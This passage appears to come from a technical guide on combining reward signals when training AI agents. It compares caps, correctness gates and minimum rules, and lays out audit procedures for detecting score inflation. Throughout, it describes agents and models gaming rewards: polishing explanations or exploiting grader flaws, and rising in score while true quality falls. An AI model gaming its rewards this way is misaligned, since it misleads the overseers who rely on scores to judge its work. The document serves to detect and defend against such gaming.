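A cap works best on a group of signals that one act can raise together. In the original weighted sum, a patch that failed a quarter of the tests could score 0.80 if the agent maximised the explanation mark and the requester and peer ratings. If the evaluator caps the combined contribution of those three signals at 0.30, the same patch scores 0.70. The agent still gains by inflating the three signals until their combined contribution reaches 0.30, because the cap has no effect below that level.

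Gates protect the most important condition more directly. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives instructions to a cutting machine a score of 0 if the tool would collide with something, however close the finished shape is. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against known manipulations. An evaluator could also give a score of 0 to a patch that changes the test files.

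*Multi-Reward Hacking* compares several rules by training two small Qwen models on mathematics. The main reward was for a correct answer. The second reward was for an answer shorter than 200 tokens in one experiment, and for a negative final number in another. The second experiment imitated a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved at least once in four tries:

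| Training rule | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Each reward normalised separately, equal weights | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
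| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

The 0.9 and 0.1 weights were safe in only one of four cases. *Multi-Reward Hacking* attributes such failures to hard problems on which every attempt is wrong, because GRPO then cancels the effect of the small weight, as it also does when every attempt is right. In the negative-answer experiment with the smaller model, lower weights delayed the collapse but none prevented it.

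The gate gave no credit for a short wrong answer, half credit for a long correct one and full credit for a short correct one. The 4B model's answers were 44% shorter than with correctness-only training, and it solved about five percentage points fewer problems. That seems a reasonable trade if brevity matters. But the gate checked each answer against the correct one, which protects far better than an incomplete test suite. The flawed billing patch would pass a gate based on the hidden tests, and when every attempt in a group passed, training would still reward only the explanation.

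A gate also makes the model satisfy the second reward less often. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the GDPO-trained model's accuracy on hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of its answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

*What Broke & Why* recommends gating rather than endlessly re-tuning weights, and reports that a correctness gate stopped the hacking in its own agent. It adds that a gate leaves the model nothing to learn from if hardly any attempts pass. For such tasks, it suggests training first on worked examples, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier jobs.

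Gates are sensitive to mistakes in the tests. If one of 20 tests fails at random, a correct patch loses 0.02 under the original weighted sum but loses its whole score under a gate that requires every test to pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a softer gate for graded criteria. An answer gets 0 if it clearly fails one essential requirement or only partly meets two or more, so a single partial failure does not reduce the score to 0.

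*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another alternative, which is to group related criteria and give credit only when all of them hold. This stops an answer from making up for a missed critical point with several easy ones. But if a group has five criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, it will reject 23% of answers that meet all five.

Taking the minimum can put the most pressure on the wrong signal, even though it sounds even stricter. Before any audit, the flawed patch's lowest signal is its explanation mark of 0.6. Polishing the explanation until its mark reaches 0.7 raises the score by 0.1, ten times as much as under the weighted sum.

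The minimum is also noisy. If five signals all have a true value of 0.7 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their minimum averages 0.58 and has a standard deviation of 0.067, compared with 0.045 for a plain average. Using the minimum makes sense when there are a few accurate signals that all have to be high, but not when there are five opinions of very different quality.

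For the billing agent, the best combination is probably a gate on carefully checked tests, a joint cap on the opinions that the explanation can influence, and low weights under that cap. The evaluator should still add tests whenever most groups pass all the existing ones.

### Comparing the rise in score with the rise in quality

Whatever rule the evaluator chooses, it needs a measure of quality that training doesn't reward. It can get one by auditing a random sample of finished jobs and keeping those results out of the training score. Wahi defines the gap between the average score $\hat{J}$ and the average true quality $J$ of a model $\pi$ as

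$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

and suggests also reporting how far the gap has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_0$, which is $g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)$. The starting gap may just mean that the score is generous. A change in the gap is better evidence that training has inflated it. Both measures have to use the same scale, since a change of units would otherwise change the gap.

A practical procedure is:

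1. Before training, score a large set of jobs and audit a random sample of them.
2. At regular points during training, repeat this with jobs of the same kind and difficulty.
3. Don't tell the auditors which version of the agent did the work, and mix in some old jobs to check whether their standards have changed.
4. Subtract the rise in audited quality from the rise in score, and compare the result with its standard error.
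5. Multiply the rise in each signal by its weight to see which ones raised the score.

Suppose the score rises from 70 to 84 and audited quality from 68 to 69, both out of 100. The score has gained 14 points and quality 1, so about 13 points are unexplained. With 100 audits each time and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the change in audited quality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{100}+\frac{15^2}{100}} \approx 2.1$$

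A 95% interval for the real change in quality is about −3 to 5 points. If the average scores cover enough jobs that their own error is negligible, between 9 and 17 points of the rise are unexplained, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

Detecting small changes takes many more audits. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 450 audits each time. Auditing the old and new agents on the same jobs can reduce the standard error, because some jobs are harder than others. If the two agents' results on the same job have a correlation of 0.5, 100 pairs give a standard error of 1.5 points.

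Some of the unexplained points may not be inflation. A one-point rise in score may never have meant a full point of audited quality. If past improvements raised quality by half a point for each point of score, the evaluator should have expected a gain of 7, and quality is 6 points short of that. The auditors may also miss something the score measures. The evaluator can use the breakdown by signal to decide what to test first. If the explanation mark supplied most of the 14 points, the first test should be an inflation test on the new agent's explanations.

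The evaluator should look at the two averages as well as the gap. If both fall by 10 points, the gap doesn't change but the agent is worse.

Checking quality early in training isn't enough, because it can decline later. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on one set of medical grading criteria and measured its quality on a different medical benchmark. Score and quality rose together until about step 240, so a check at step 200 would have shown no sign of trouble. Quality peaked at 31.2% and then fell, and by step 600 it was lower than at step 240. The score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

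The developer can go back to the version with the highest audited quality, but the top result is partly luck, so the evaluator should audit that version again on fresh jobs before reporting its quality.

### When to measure resistance again

It is reasonable to repeat the inflation tests and recalculate the weights when:

- the unexplained rise in the score is more than twice its standard error;
- all attempts pass the tests in a much larger share of groups than before;
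- the developer changes the base model, the judge model or the tools the agent can use;
- the agent starts doing a new kind of job.

Adding a new signal is another reason to re-estimate the weights, as OpenAI's experience with user ratings in the GPT-4o update suggests. Otherwise, the evaluator should keep the weights fixed to avoid restarting the cycle of gaming and re-estimation, and announce the rule for changing them in advance.

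An inflation test before training measures how much the starting model, or a tester, can inflate the score in the time allowed, but training makes far more attempts. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's explanations contains a phrase that gets an undeserved high mark from the judge model. A test with 50 explanations has a 0.5% chance of including the phrase, but a million training attempts will include it about 100 times. Training rewards the phrase and makes it more common, and soon the agent can use it every time with no extra effort. The judge model hasn't changed, but its score no longer has the resistance to inflation that justified its weight.

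*Multi-Reward Hacking* found this pattern in behaviours that were extremely rare in the starting models but became dominant once they earned a reward. To choose which signal to use as a gate, the paper trained a separate copy of the model on each signal alone for 300 steps and measured how far each copy moved from the original. On the two Qwen models, the copies trained on the secondary signals moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness.

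An evaluator could use the same short training runs as a tougher inflation test by training one copy only on the explanation mark, another only on the requester's rating, and so on, then auditing a random sample of each copy's work. If the explanation mark rises by 20 points and audited quality by 1, the mark should get very little weight, even if earlier testers found it hard to inflate. Measuring how much each copy changes is not enough, because a copy trained on the hidden tests might hardly change and still get every leap year wrong.
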